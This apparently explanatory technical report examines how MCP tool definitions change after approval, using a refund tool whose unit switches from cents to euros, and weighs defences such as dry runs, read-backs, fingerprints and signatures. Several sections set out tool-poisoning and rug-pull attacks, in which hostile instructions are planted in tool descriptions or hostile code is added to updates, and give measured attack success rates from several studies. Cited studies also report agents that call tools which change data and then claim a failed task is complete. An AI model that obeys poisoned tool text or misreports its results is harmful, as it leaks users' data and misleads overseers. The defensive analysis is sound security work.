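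- The repaired call must go to the tool named in the original call. If the original named none, the model may choose only from tools that someone at the shop has already checked, including who runs them.
- The repaired call must contain the same values as the original. After change B, these are `u_1042` and 5000, and a short program can compare them. A new required field goes to the support worker.
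- The client repairs only faults that its own validator finds in a freshly fetched schema. MCP marks invalid inputs and broken business rules with the same `isError` flag, so the flag alone can't show whether the server has refused.
- The client allows one or two attempts and never sends the same rejected call again.

The rule about values has a drawback. Suppose the company makes changes B and C in one release. The server would reject the old call because of `user_id`, and nobody would lose money. But a repair that renames the field and keeps the 5000 would pay out 5,000 euros. A model that rewrote the call from the new definition might convert the amount correctly, but the client would block the call because a value had changed. For a tool that moves money, the client should therefore show the support worker any repaired call if more than field names have changed in the tool's definition.

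## Calls that pass every schema check and still do the wrong thing

After change C switches the amount from cents to euros, a call based on a stale definition still passes validation and returns success, but it pays out 5,000 euros instead of 50.

### Three properties of a call

Three separate things can be right or wrong about a call:

- It is well formed if it fits the schema that the server currently uses.
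- It means what the agent intended if the server interprets it the way the model did when writing it.
- It has the right effect if it does what the user wanted and nothing else.

The support worker wants to refund 50 euros in every row below.

| Situation | Well formed | Means what the agent intended | Right effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool, agent sends 5000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Original tool, agent misreads the request as 80 euros and sends 8000 | Yes | Yes | No |
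| Change B, agent sends the old `user_id` | No | No | No |
| Change C, agent with the old definition sends 5000 | Yes | No | No |
| Change F, agent sends 5000 | Yes | Yes | No, the server also copies the data |
| Change C, agent with the old definition misreads the request as 50 cents and sends 50 | Yes | No | Yes |

In the last row, two mistakes cancel out, so one correct refund doesn't prove that the agent understood the tool. Its next refund could be 100 times too large.

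A validator tests only whether a call is well formed. Scott Lee titled his 2026 article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, *A Valid Tool Call Can Still Be an Invalid Effect*. A schema describes a message, but the message's effect also depends on the server's code and data, and whether that effect is right depends on what the user wanted. The engineer who blogs as tian describes a refund tool that takes cents and receives dollars, which is almost the same example as change C.

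### Failures without an error message

A silent failure is a call that returns no error but has the wrong result or effect. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) similarly distinguishes signalled failures, such as a timeout, from unsignalled ones, where the reply looks successful but is empty, cut short or otherwise unusable. Whether a failure was signalled explained almost all the variation in how often agents made up values their tools had not returned.

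Change C is harder to detect than an empty reply because nothing is missing. The opposite can also happen, with the server reporting a refund that never takes place. tianpan.co's *When Tools Lie* (2026) describes servers that queue a request and immediately return success, although the program that should process the queue has stopped.

Microsoft measured how many failures don't show up in an agent's own records. It ran 12 models through 121,680 valid trials and checked the database at the end of each, and about 66% of the trials failed this check. In 67% of those failures, the agent had called at least one tool that changes data, its last tool response contained no explicit error, and its final message signalled that the task was complete. The failures include every kind of agent mistake, so the figures don't measure how often changed tools cause silent failures.

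### Whether agents notice

An agent might still notice a wrong result by itself. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested this with 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, whose simulated services include travel booking, share trading and a ticketing system. In each faulty trial, software inserted one of four faults and then let the tools work normally:

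- The call timed out.
- The tool was missing, and the agent received a message that it was unavailable.
- The call failed with an unknown-argument error, as if someone had renamed a field.
- The call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60% or a list with an item missing.

The trials used six models, in three pairs from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. One model in each pair reasoned at length before answering and the other did not. Kraishan analysed 1,694 of the 1,920 trials, leaving out those in which the planned fault never occurred.

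| What the agent received | Treated the result as a problem | Ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| Normal result | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Unknown-argument error | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Across the three explicit errors, agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials. For wrong values they did so in 58.8%, but that figure overstates how often they noticed the error, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked.

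The last column measures recovery, and its baseline is 63.3% because two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task often ended differently. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. Wrong values seemed to have little effect on it, but Kraishan altered only what the tool returned, and the simulated service had still done what a correct call would do. Change C instead leaves the customer's balance wrong, while the reply may be accurate. A reply of "Refunded 5000 euros" gives the agent a better clue than most agents had in the experiment, but "Refund successful" gives it none.

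*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) comes closer to change C. It reports an experiment that replaced one argument in an agent's first call with a wrong value that still fitted the schema. It was rare for agents to notice the wrong result and repeat the call correctly.

Using a model that reasons longer may not help. In Kraishan's trials, the reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the models they were paired with, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally often. The trials included only three pairs, too few to settle the matter, and the Qwen pair showed the clearest difference.

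Kraishan also tried adding a line to the prompt that asked the agent to check each result against what it expected. Agents noticed wrong values 59.6% of the time with the line and 60.6% without it. Kraishan ran this test only on the two Claude models. An earlier study by Sun and colleagues found that a short warning did help, but their models judged a single output on request, while Kraishan's had to spot the error in the middle of a task. A shop that wants every refund checked should put the check in code rather than in the prompt.

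These rates are based on what the agents wrote, as classified by another model. Its classifications matched a human reader's in 86% of the trials that both read. An agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counts as having missed it.

### What a test before release can catch

A team can also test a changed tool for silent failures before letting an agent use it. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements of such testing, but they come from repaired programs, not live tool calls or web services.

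The study has 73 tasks and covers 60 documented changes in CPython (the standard version of Python), Node.js (software that runs JavaScript outside a browser) and the database program SQLite. Some changes are silent. For example, Python's `sum()` now adds decimal numbers more accurately, so a total may no longer match the one stored in a ledger.

In most of the study, a repair was a choice from a menu of code fragments, so the researchers could run every possible repair, use hidden inputs to identify the wrong ones, and count how many of those a release check would let through. The check ran each repaired program on a few visible inputs and tested whether the output met the requirements. With typical inputs, it passed 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input, written from the release note to test the documented change, cut this to 6.5%. The share of correct repairs that the check rejected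 stayed at 1.0%.

An earlier study by the same team tested a weaker check, which required only that the program ran and that its output had the right form. This check passed 80% of wrong repairs. That figure is the closest available measure of what schema validation alone misses, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

The researchers had written both the extra inputs and the hidden ones, which might have made the two sets too similar. They therefore asked GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model, to write up to three inputs per task from the release note and the requirements, without seeing the program. These did nearly as well. The table gives the share of wrong programs that passed the check:

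| Wrong programs tested | Typical inputs | With one input from the release note | With up to three inputs by GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the original menu | 41.0% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| All on a menu with hard distractors | 33.7% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Hard distractors only | 99.0% | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Whole programs by gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% | |
| Whole programs by Qwen3.6 | 65.3% | 11.3% | |
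| Whole programs by GPT-5.6-luna | 71.3% | 48.1% | |

The hard distractors are 233 extra fragments that the researchers selected because they give the old output on typical inputs. The 16.8% is an average over tasks. Across all tasks combined, 31 of 297 such programs passed, all in seven tasks. Many had a limit that was slightly off or a rule that was too broad, which a single input can miss because it tests only one point in the range that changed. When GPT-5.6-luna's inputs were added to the release-note input, only 10 of the 297 still passed.

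In the last three rows, models wrote the whole program themselves. Only 23 of the 199 GPT-5.6-luna programs that ran cleanly were wrong, but the extra input failed to expose nearly half of those. The 48.1% is a rough estimate because it comes from so few wrong programs. It is still a reason to keep the test even when a model is usually right.

The check's reliability also depends on which model writes the inputs. Two smaller open models both failed the tests the researchers had set in advance for this task. Even GPT-5.6-luna did worse when it could declare that the old output no longer applied to some of its inputs. Removing those inputs raised the share of wrong repairs that passed the check from 7.0% to 15.7%, because the model had tended to exclude the inputs that revealed the change.

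Chen and colleagues, who make no claim about web services, report one small case from earlier work, with six tasks on simulated services. Three repairs finished without an error and returned every required field, but failed a fuller check. Each had reused an old login token, which the simulated service happened to accept, although the task required a new login.

### Reading the state back

In a read-back, the client reads the relevant record before and after a call and compares the difference with what the user wanted. For a refund, it could read the total refunded to customer `u_1042`. After change C, the total rises by 5,000 euros instead of 50, so the client stops the agent after one overpayment.

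The client must get the expected amount from somewhere other than the model's call, such as a field where the support worker typed "50.00 EUR". It also needs the unit of the number it reads. If the payment company's record contains only `5000`, a client that still interprets amounts as cents will mark the refund as correct. The shop's bank statement avoids this problem, but the entry may take days to appear.

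A read-back adds two requests per refund. It can also raise false alarms, because some services write to one copy of a database and read from another that lags behind. tianpan.co warns that an agent that sees the old value may write again, which here would mean a second refund. A mismatch should therefore go to a person and never trigger another attempt. The check misses change F, because the refund record looks correct.

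### Testing invariants

An invariant is a rule that must hold whatever the user asks for. For refunds, the natural invariant is that a customer never gets back more than they paid. If the lamp cost 80 euros, the customer can't get back more than 80 euros for it.

The same rule gives different results depending on where it runs. A client with the stale definition compares 5,000 cents with 8,000 cents and allows the call. The payment company's server compares 5,000 euros with 80 euros and rejects it. The rule has to check the amount of money that will actually move, because checking the arguments under the old unit repeats the agent's mistake.

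Even on the server, the rule has a gap. If the shop owes *r* euros on a payment of *p* euros, the stale call asks for 100*r*, and the server rejects it only if

`100r > p`

For the lamp, this rule catches every refund above 80 cents. But a 15-euro refund for a scratch on a 2,000-euro sofa would become 1,500 euros and pass. The rule would also miss the opposite change, from euros to cents, because refunds 100 times too small never exceed the payment.

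The comparison takes almost no work once the payment record is available. Exceptions are harder, such as when a customer should get the price back plus compensation for a ruined carpet. Either a support worker has to handle these by hand, or the shop has to loosen the rule.

### Dry runs

In a dry run, the server reports what a call would do without doing it. After change C, the report might read "Would refund 5,000.00 EUR to customer u_1042". The client sees that this doesn't match the 50 euros the support worker entered and discards the call.

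*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* tests EffectGuard, a program that dry-runs risky actions, asks for approval of the predicted effect and checks the prediction again just before execution. Real models proposed 1,377 valid actions in four simulated settings. When users approved the tool, the session or the arguments, 7.8% of the proposals did more than the user had approved, compared with none under EffectGuard.

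A dry run adds a request and some delay to each refund, and the payment company has to build it. The dry run's report also has to state the unit of currency, because a client that sends amounts in cents would accept a bare "5000" as correct. The prediction can be wrong if the dry run uses different code from the real call, or if the company updates the server between the two. A company that secretly copied data, as in change F, would have no reason to mention it in the report.

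If the company offers no dry run, the shop could test with a tiny real refund. It could buy something cheap through its own customer account and have a script refund one cent every morning by sending an `amount` of 1. After change C, the account would receive one euro instead of one cent, which would reveal the change at a cost of 99 cents. Refunds made between the change and the next morning's test would still be wrong.

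### Replaying old cases

A shop that keeps records of past refunds can test a new version of its refund tool against them in an environment where no money moves. It can replay the old calls to check whether the tool still handles them correctly, or give the agent the old requests to check whether it makes the right calls to the new version.

Replaying the calls shows whether they still have the same effect. The test sends the same value as last week, 5000, and checks that the test customer's balance rises by 50 euros. After change C, the balance rises by 5,000 euros, so the test fails, though it would have passed if it checked only for a success message.

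Replaying the requests shows whether the agent handles the change correctly. Given "refund 50 euros" and the new definition, the agent should now send 50. Because the correct argument has changed, the test has to compare the money the customer receives, which should stay the same.

Replaying requests uses model calls. A single refund should vary less from run to run than Kraishan's longer tasks did, but the shop still needs to run each request several times on both versions to tell a real change from ordinary variation. Old cases may also contain customers' personal data, which the shop should remove before replaying them.

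Replaying any past refund would expose change C, because C affects every amount. Other changes affect only certain calls. A replay would miss a changed default for new code repositories, like the one in GitHub's server, if every recorded call set `private` explicitly. Past cases are also mostly typical, and typical inputs let many wrong repairs through in Chen and colleagues' study.

### Testing the documented change

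The remedy in that study was a test written from the release note. For change C, the note might read "Amounts are now in euros". A tester would look for refunds this could affect in ways the old cases don't show, and might try one of 49.90 euros.

The old tool could refund 49.90 euros because it took the `amount` in cents, as 4990. The new tool takes euros, but the company left the field's type as `integer`, so it can't accept 49.9. The model might round to 50, or it might send 4990 because that fits the schema, and the customer would then receive 4,990 euros. The agent should make no refund and explain the problem to the support worker. An agent could pass every test that uses a 50-euro refund and still fail this one.

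A person can write the test in a few minutes, or a capable model can draft it, using the company's release note. If there is no release note, the tester can compare the old and new definitions, which in change C would show "in cents" replaced by "in euros". If the change appears in neither the note nor the definitions, the tester has nothing to base the test on. When the note mentions a limit, testing a few amounts near it will cover more of the changed range than a single test.

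### Actions that can't be undone

A read-back works well for a calendar entry because the client can delete a wrong one. After a wrong refund, the shop has to ask the customer to return the money, and a deleted file or sent email may be impossible to undo. For these actions, the useful checks are the ones that finish before the call takes effect.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) proposes labelling each tool by its effect. A tool only computes, only reads, makes a change that someone can correct later, or makes one that no one can take back. The paper calls an agent's run safe if it meets three conditions:

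- The user confirmed every irreversible call beforehand.
- The agent read the relevant state before changing it.
- The agent never repeated a change that is unsafe to repeat.

Confirmation alone would do little against change C. A support worker who sees `amount: 5000` and remembers that amounts are in cents will approve the call. The confirmation has to show the predicted effect, "5,000.00 EUR", which in practice requires a dry run.

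Preventing repeats also takes more than blocking identical calls. After a timeout in Kraishan's trials, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row 21.4% of the time, but only 1.1% of the trials contained three identical calls in a row. An agent that is unsure whether a refund went through might try again with a slightly different amount. The shop's software should therefore match refunds by customer and order, and hold any second refund for the support worker.

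If the payment company offers no dry run, a waiting period can help. If the shop's software holds each refund in a queue for an hour, a support worker can cancel a wrong one, but only if something reveals the mistake in that time. The queued call wouldn't reveal Change C, because it still contains a plausible 5000. If the payment company holds the refund instead and lists it as "5,000.00 EUR, pending", the client can read that entry and cancel in time. The waiting period delays every customer's refund by an hour.

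## Whether it is still the same tool

A record of 500 correct refunds is good evidence about the next refund only if the shop is still calling the same tool. The payment company can rewrite the code behind `create_refund` or move it to another server, and the agent will still see a tool with the same name. Whether it counts as the same tool depends on what the client compares.

### Six things to compare

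| Comparison | What a match establishes | Changes to the refund tool it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The server still offers a tool called `create_refund` | None |
| Address | The client is contacting the same network address | None |
| Version number | The company reports the same version | Any for which the company raises the number |
| Fingerprint | The model reads the same definition | A, B, C and E |
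| Signer | Someone with the same signing key approved the definition | E, if the attacker lacks the key |
| Running code | The server runs the same program | All six, if the comparison includes definitions and settings |

Change D adds a second tool without changing `create_refund`, so a client that compares only definitions has to compare the whole catalogue to detect the change.

A tool server can keep its name while everything else about it changes. Kraishan found 370 servers in the MCP registry, 4.2% of those with more than one version, that had moved to a different host under the same name. The protocol doesn't notify clients that have already installed such a server of the move. Most of the moves were probably ordinary changes of hosting provider, but a client that compares only names can't distinguish those from a takeover. Some clients do rely on names; *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane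 and Banerjee, 2026) reports that the code editor VS Code keeps an approval as long as the tool's identifier stays the same.

A tool's version number is only its operator's claim about which version is running. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) gives the example of a wallpaper tool that starts uploading the user's financial documents while still labelled version 1.0.

### Rug pulls

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes a rug pull as a malicious server changing a tool's description after the client has approved it. The company compares this to attacks on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, where attackers have uploaded packages and later added harmful code. This definition covers change E. Bhatt and colleagues also count changes to what a tool does or which data it accesses, so their definition includes change F. The broader definition is more useful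 to a shop because either change can leak customers' data.

A hostile description works only if the model follows it, and models differ widely in how often they do. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran 45 attack scenarios with 18 models in 12 frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that gave a clear result, ranging from 0.4% with Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% with Amazon Nova Pro. Nine of the frameworks had success rates within three percentage points of one another, and none had a deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions.

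These rates cover poisoned tools in general, including ones that were hostile from the start. The researchers counted an attack as successful once the agent had sent a call containing the attacker's address or read a planted file. For only 12.1% of the successes, they confirmed that a planted secret had left the system. The scenarios came from published techniques, so some models may have scored well because they had seen similar attacks in training.

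Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a case closer to change E in *Beyond Prompt Injection*. They had seven agent products, including Claude Code and Codex, accept a harmless tool, and then added hostile instructions to its description. The attack reached its goal in 20.2% of tasks and failed in the rest mostly because the model ignored the instructions. A shop could therefore lower its risk considerably by choosing a resistant model, but fingerprinting works with any model because the client can withhold the new text from it.

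### How fingerprinting works

A fingerprint is a cryptographic hash of a tool definition. The client would compute and use it like this:

1. Take everything in the definition that could reach the model or affect the call: the name, title, description, input schema, output schema and annotations. The input schema includes the descriptions of its fields.
2. Put this in a canonical form, which means writing equal definitions identically. The client sorts the names within each JSON object, removes the spaces between elements and uses one text encoding.
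3. Apply a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns text of any length into 256 bits. Changing a single letter produces a different result, and nobody knows a practical way to write another text with the same hash.
4. When someone approves the tool, store the fingerprint with the server's identity and the full definition. The hash reveals that something changed, but a reviewer needs the old text to see what.
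5. Each time the client fetches the tool list, compute the fingerprints again, before the model sees any definitions.
6. If a fingerprint matches the stored one, give the definition to the model. Otherwise, withhold the tool, and either block it or ask for a new approval.

In short, the client computes

`fingerprint = SHA256(canonical(definition))`

and accepts the tool only if this equals the approved value. To cover the whole catalogue, it can sort the tools by name, put their fingerprints in a list and hash the list.

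Without step 2, an update to the payment company's server software could change only the spacing of the definition and still set off an alarm at every shop. Sorting names doesn't remove every false alarm, because the order of a list is meaningful in JSON. If the software starts to write `["amount", "user_id"]` under `required`, the fingerprint changes although the rule is the same. A client can sort that list too, since its order doesn't affect validation.

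The choice of what to hash determines which changes the client can see:

| Hashed part | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's description | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The input schema | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| The whole definition | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Every definition in the catalogue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Hashing the input schema reveals change C only because the description of `amount` repeats the unit. If the company had written "in cents" only in the tool's description, the hash would not have changed when the unit switched to euros.

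A catalogue fingerprint can change even when the company hasn't changed anything. For example, when the shop promotes a trainee, the server may add `create_refund` to that person's list. The client should therefore also keep each tool's fingerprint, so it can tell which tool is new.

None of the 12 frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compares a new tool list with the previous one. All of them fetch the list at most once per session, so a client would have to keep a hash of the list between sessions to have anything to compare. The researchers recommend storing and comparing hashes, and they reported the missing protection to the project behind MCP's software kit. The project rejected the report and replied that clients should guard against rug pulls by reviewing the calls themselves, because an attacker would control any notification.

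The reply is right about notifications, since a hostile server can withhold them, but a fingerprint works without them. Reviewing calls is also a weak defence against change E, because the confirmation box shows a call's arguments but not the description that led the model to write them.

### Trust on first use

One way to choose the first fingerprint is trust on first use, in which the client records what a server offers at first contact and treats any later difference as suspect. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) presents mcp-context-protector, a program that works this way and sits between the client and the server.

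When a user installs a new server, the program blocks all its tools and withholds their descriptions from the client until the user has read and approved the tool descriptions, the parameter descriptions and the server's general instructions to the model. The program saves the approved configuration in a local database. If a tool is new or its description or parameters change, the program blocks that tool until the user approves it. If the general instructions change, it blocks the whole server.

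With this program, changes A, B, C and E would stop refunds until someone at the shop had read the new definition. After change D, refunds would continue and only `issue_credit` would be unavailable. Change F would pass.

The first approval is the weak point, because if the original definition contains a hostile instruction and the user overlooks it, the program will keep accepting that definition. Trail of Bits lets users add a separate program that scans a configuration for prompt injection, but such scans miss many attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli tested simple pattern checks on descriptions. The checks rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, usually for mentioning another tool by name.

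Trail of Bits released the program in beta in July 2025, and the company's page *Model Context Protocol* still lists it. Few products seem to have anything similar built in. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight clients and scanners and found none that asks for a new approval when a tool's input schema starts to accept more, although they couldn't determine the behaviour of two. A software kit from Vercel can flag any changed definition, but developers have to turn the check on. Invariant Labs designed the scanner in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) partly to guard against rug pulls, but it recorded only the description, so it would have missed changes A and B.

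### Signed definitions

A fingerprint shows that a definition has changed, but not who changed it. Bhatt and colleagues propose digital signatures for this in an extension of MCP called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI). The payment company would create two linked keys, keep the private one secret and publish the other. It would sign each definition with the private key, including a version number and the permissions the tool needs. The client would then do the following:

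1. Check the signature with the published key, and reject the tool if the check fails.
2. If the version is the one it approved before, compare the definition's hash with the stored hash. If they differ, ask for a new approval.
3. If the version is newer, ask for approval. If it is older, allow it, warn the user or block it, depending on the shop's policy.
4. After approval, store the version, hash and permissions.

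Checking for older versions is valuable because a rollback can be as harmful as an update, as the example of GitHub's server showed.

A signature stops an intruder who can edit definitions on the payment company's server but doesn't have the private key. It also stops an impostor who publishes a tool under the company's name. The company itself, or a thief who has copied the key, can still sign a changed definition.

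Bhatt and colleagues also suggest including a hash of the formal description of the service behind the tool, so that changes to the service force a new version. This could expose a change to the service's inputs or outputs. But Change F can happen without altering either, and the wallpaper tool can start uploading documents without altering them too. In both cases the old definition and its signature remain valid. A limit on what the tool may access could still stop the wallpaper tool if the user's computer enforces it.

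ETDI is still a proposal, demonstrated in a modified version of MCP's Python kit. Trail of Bits points out that makers of both clients and servers would have to manage signing keys and change how they work, which MCP doesn't require today. In September 2026 Kraishan still described signing as largely absent from the MCP ecosystem, so the shop can't yet expect the payment company to offer it.

### Packages and registries

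Many MCP servers are packages that users download from indexes such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript and run on their own computers. A shop can pin a package by installing one exact version and recording a hash of its files. Kan and colleagues recommend also hashing the packages it depends on, since an update to one of them can change what the tool does without changing the tool's version.

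The official MCP registry doesn't store tool definitions, so a client can't look up the correct fingerprint for `create_refund` there. According to Trail of Bits, there is also no standard for how registries review code or which attacks they look for.

Kraishan's data suggest that unannounced changes are a reason for caution. Servers with at least one such change had almost three times the odds of a serious security finding. But the scanner behind those findings was right in only 56% of the cases Kraishan checked by hand, and it had more chances to raise an alarm on servers with more code. A server's popularity on GitHub offered little protection.

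### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025 a real package changed much as the refund tool did in change F. A developer with no connection to Postmark, a service that companies use to send email, had published an MCP server called `postmark-mcp` on npm. According to the security company Koi, which discovered the problem, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address at another of the developer's projects.

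The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September. Nine days later, OSV, an open database of software vulnerabilities, published *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), which also lists 1.0.16 as the first harmful version. Postmark confirmed this sequence and stressed that it had never published its own MCP server on npm.

The scale of the damage is uncertain. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that a fifth were in active use, which it took to mean 300 organisations. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, as Koi assumed, 3,000 to 15,000 emails would have been copied daily. Only the download count was measured, and an organisation that hadn't yet updated to 1.0.16 would have had no emails copied. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi asked about it, but this didn't remove the copies already on people's machines.

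Most of the six comparisons would have missed this change. The name and the developer stayed the same, so a signature from that developer would have been valid. The tool's definition probably stayed the same too, because Koi reports that the extra recipient was the only change. The agent would have seen emails go out successfully.

Pinning version 1.0.15 would have kept the harmful line out until someone decided to update. That person would then have needed to compare the new code with the old, because a single added line is almost impossible to find otherwise. A shop that had first checked the publisher, by asking Postmark where to get its server, would never have installed the package.

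### If the definition is unchanged, is the tool safe?

A client that relies on fingerprints treats an unchanged definition as a sign that the tool is still safe. This inference has four premises:

1. The approved definition was safe.
2. The fingerprint covers everything from the server that the model reads.
3. A tool with the same definition does the same thing.
4. Nothing outside the definition changes how the agent uses the tool.

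The premise about approval depends on the reviewer. A hurried one can miss a hostile sentence, and the fingerprint then preserves the mistake.

Premise 2 can be true of definitions if the client hashes all of them, along with any general instructions from the server, but it can't be true of results. The model reads the text that `create_refund` returns after each call, and that text is supposed to vary, so the client has no approved version to compare it with. A server could leave its definitions unchanged and put a hostile instruction in a result.

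Premise 3 is false even when the software isn't malicious. Kim and Kang compared two releases of DBHub, an MCP server that connects agents to databases. Version 0.22.2 changed data in a mode that should have been read-only, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call in all five trials. They list this among the cases where comparing definitions or fetching them again can't reveal the difference.

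Kan and colleagues tested the premise with hostile updates. Their tool cleaned up text formatting. After each agent product had accepted the tool, they replaced its code with a version that did the same job but also performed one of three forbidden actions, such as overwriting an unrelated file. They left its name, description and schema unchanged. In the main test, the forbidden action succeeded in all 2,100 tasks, and the user still got the cleaned text in 99.6% of them.

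The products ran the new code as they would run any tool, and the model had no decision to make about it, which helps explain the 100% success rate. The experiment shows that permissions granted to the old code carried over to the new code in all seven products, but it can't show how often real developers release such updates.

Premise 4 fails when another tool's description is poisoned, because the agent may then misuse `create_refund` even though its fingerprint still matches. Invariant Labs demonstrated this kind of attack with tools from two servers. A client can prevent it by fingerprinting every tool from every server, including tools that seem harmless.

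A matching fingerprint therefore rules out changes C and E to `create_refund` since its approval, and leaves the tool's behaviour open.

### Code the shop runs itself, and code it doesn't

If a server runs on the shop's own computers, the shop can keep an approved version for as long as it likes and inspect each new one before using it. Kan and colleagues tried three ways of inspecting updates, and each had a serious gap.

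- Accepting only small changes to the code didn't work, because some harmful updates were smaller than ordinary new features. A limit strict enough to block all three harmful updates also blocked 22 of 40 harmless ones.
- A review by a language model rejected 98.3% of harmful updates when the code was readable. When the researchers made the code deliberately hard to read, it rejected 6.7%.
- Running each version in isolation and watching what it did raised an alarm for all 30 harmful runs and none of the 30 harmless ones. But it missed an update that behaved well in the test environment and misbehaved outside it. In a separate test with long documents, the check took almost two minutes and cost less than a cent.

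The third method seems to give the most benefit for the effort for a team that updates its tools every few weeks, as long as nobody treats a run that finds no problems as proof that the tool is still the same.

Pinning also blocks fixes. A company that pinned DBHub at 0.22.2 would have kept the version that ignored its read-only setting. Someone therefore has to follow security announcements for every pinned package.

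The shop can't hash the code on the payment company's server because it never receives that code. If the server reported its own hash, the shop would have to trust that the hash was correct. The shop can limit what could be stolen through change F by identifying customers with a number like `u_1042`, which is of little use to an outsider, instead of an email address.

A server's behaviour can change even when it runs locally. Suppose the payment company offered `create_refund` as a package that runs at the shop and forwards each refund to the company's machines. If the shop pinned the package, its definition would continue to read "in cents". But if the company's machines started treating amounts as euros, the fingerprint and code hash would still match, and the shop would pay out a hundred times too much. The shop can pin such a package safely only if the company keeps supporting the version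 of the service that the package was written for.

One advantage of remote servers is that they have access only to what the client sends them. A local server can usually read files and use the network with the same rights as the person who started it. Kan and colleagues recommend restricting each tool to the files and connections it needs, which limits the damage from harmful code that passes inspection.

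### The burden of review

Somebody has to look at every mismatch. In Liu and colleagues' sample, developers had changed or withdrawn about 55% of the original tools by the latest version. Trail of Bits warns, without giving figures, that people who face frequent alerts will start to miss signs of an attack or turn the protection off. A reviewer who approved mismatches out of habit would approve change E along with the typo corrections, which would make fingerprints nearly worthless.

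Ameur and colleagues measured how many approvals different rules would require. They collected 604 releases of 39 MCP server packages and compared each release with the next, which gave 565 updates.

| Rule for existing tools | New approvals over 565 updates |
|---|---|
| Ask if the input schema or a description changed | 2,004 |
| Ask if the input schema changed | 1,197 |
| Ask if the new schema could let the agent do more (the researchers' rule) | 645 |
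| Ask if some old calls would no longer be valid | 617 |

Each rule would also require approval for 907 newly added tools. Under the strictest rule, the official reference servers needed about one new approval for every three updates, while popular servers from other developers needed more than eight per update. A client can reduce interruptions by grouping all the changes in an update into one request, which would cut 2,004 requests to at most 565.

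The last two rules trigger questions about equally often, but for different changes. In one update, a tool for running commands gained a `shell` field that lets the agent choose which program interprets the command. Every old call stayed valid, so a rule based on compatibility would have accepted the update without a question. Yet an organization that had allowed only certain commands could no longer be sure what they would do. Of 580 schema changes that kept old calls valid, 412 allowed some new value or field. At least 76 of these added or widened a field that affects what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the tool runs.

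The researchers' rule would require approval for changes A and B, and for the new tool in change D. Change A would not need approval if the shop had marked `note` as harmless in advance. But the rule accepts any update that alters only descriptions, so it would let through change C, which costs the shop the most, and change E, which helps an attacker. More than half of the approvals it saves compared with the strictest rule come from ignoring descriptions. Rewording is not low-risk, given how much it lowered agents' scores in MCPEvol-Bench.

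Complicated rules can also contain mistakes. In generated test cases, an earlier version of this rule silently accepted 27 of 330 changes that gave the agent more freedom. The researchers have fixed the two causes, but comparing two hashes is far less prone to such errors. Their 39 packages aren't a representative sample, so an organization's own workload could be much lighter or heavier.

Sorting changes by what the tool can do seems safer than sorting by the kind of change alone. The shop could have a person review every change to tools that move money, send messages or delete data, and use a rule like that of Ameur and colleagues for tools that only look things up. A person should still read any new descriptions of the lookup tools, since those descriptions can affect other tools too.

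Trail of Bits recommends that organisations whose servers change often have security engineers review updates centrally. At the shop, one trained person could approve a new definition once for all support workers. The client should show that person the old and new wording side by side and highlight the differences, so that a switch from cents to euros is easy to spot in a full page of JSON.

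## What an approval covers once a tool has changed

When the shop's reviewer reads the definition of `create_refund` and clicks "approve", the approval could cover one refund or whatever the payment company offers under that name from now on. An approval is a decision to let an agent use a tool within stated limits, and software can enforce only the limits that someone has written down.

### An approval as a record

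A full record for the refund tool might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who approved it, and when | The shop's payments reviewer, 5 October 2026 |
| Which agent, for whom | The support agent, while a support worker is signed in |
| Which server | The payment company's server, at its current address |
| Which definition | `create_refund`, with the fingerprint of the text the reviewer read |
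| Which arguments | Only `user_id` and `amount`, and at most 500 euros per refund |
| Which data | The customer number and the amount, but no names, addresses or messages |
| Which credential | A token that can create refunds but can't change the shop's bank details |
| Until when | 31 December 2026, or until the definition or the server changes |

If the record leaves out an entry, the approval covers every possible value of that entry. Without the data entry, the model is allowed to copy a customer's complaint into the `note` field after change A, and if the server entry is missing, the approval also covers another company's `create_refund`. An approval that names only the tool still applies after all six changes.

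The definition matters most because other entries depend on it. For example, the client stores the 500-euro limit as the number 50000, which is correct only while the tool counts in cents.

### The Cursor flaw

When a programmer approved an MCP server in the code editor Cursor, the editor recorded little more than the server's name. A software project in Cursor can contain a configuration file that lists MCP servers, each with a name, a command that starts the server on the programmer's own machine, and arguments for that command. Cursor asked the programmer to approve an entry when it first appeared. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, report that Cursor then trusted anything listed under the same name.

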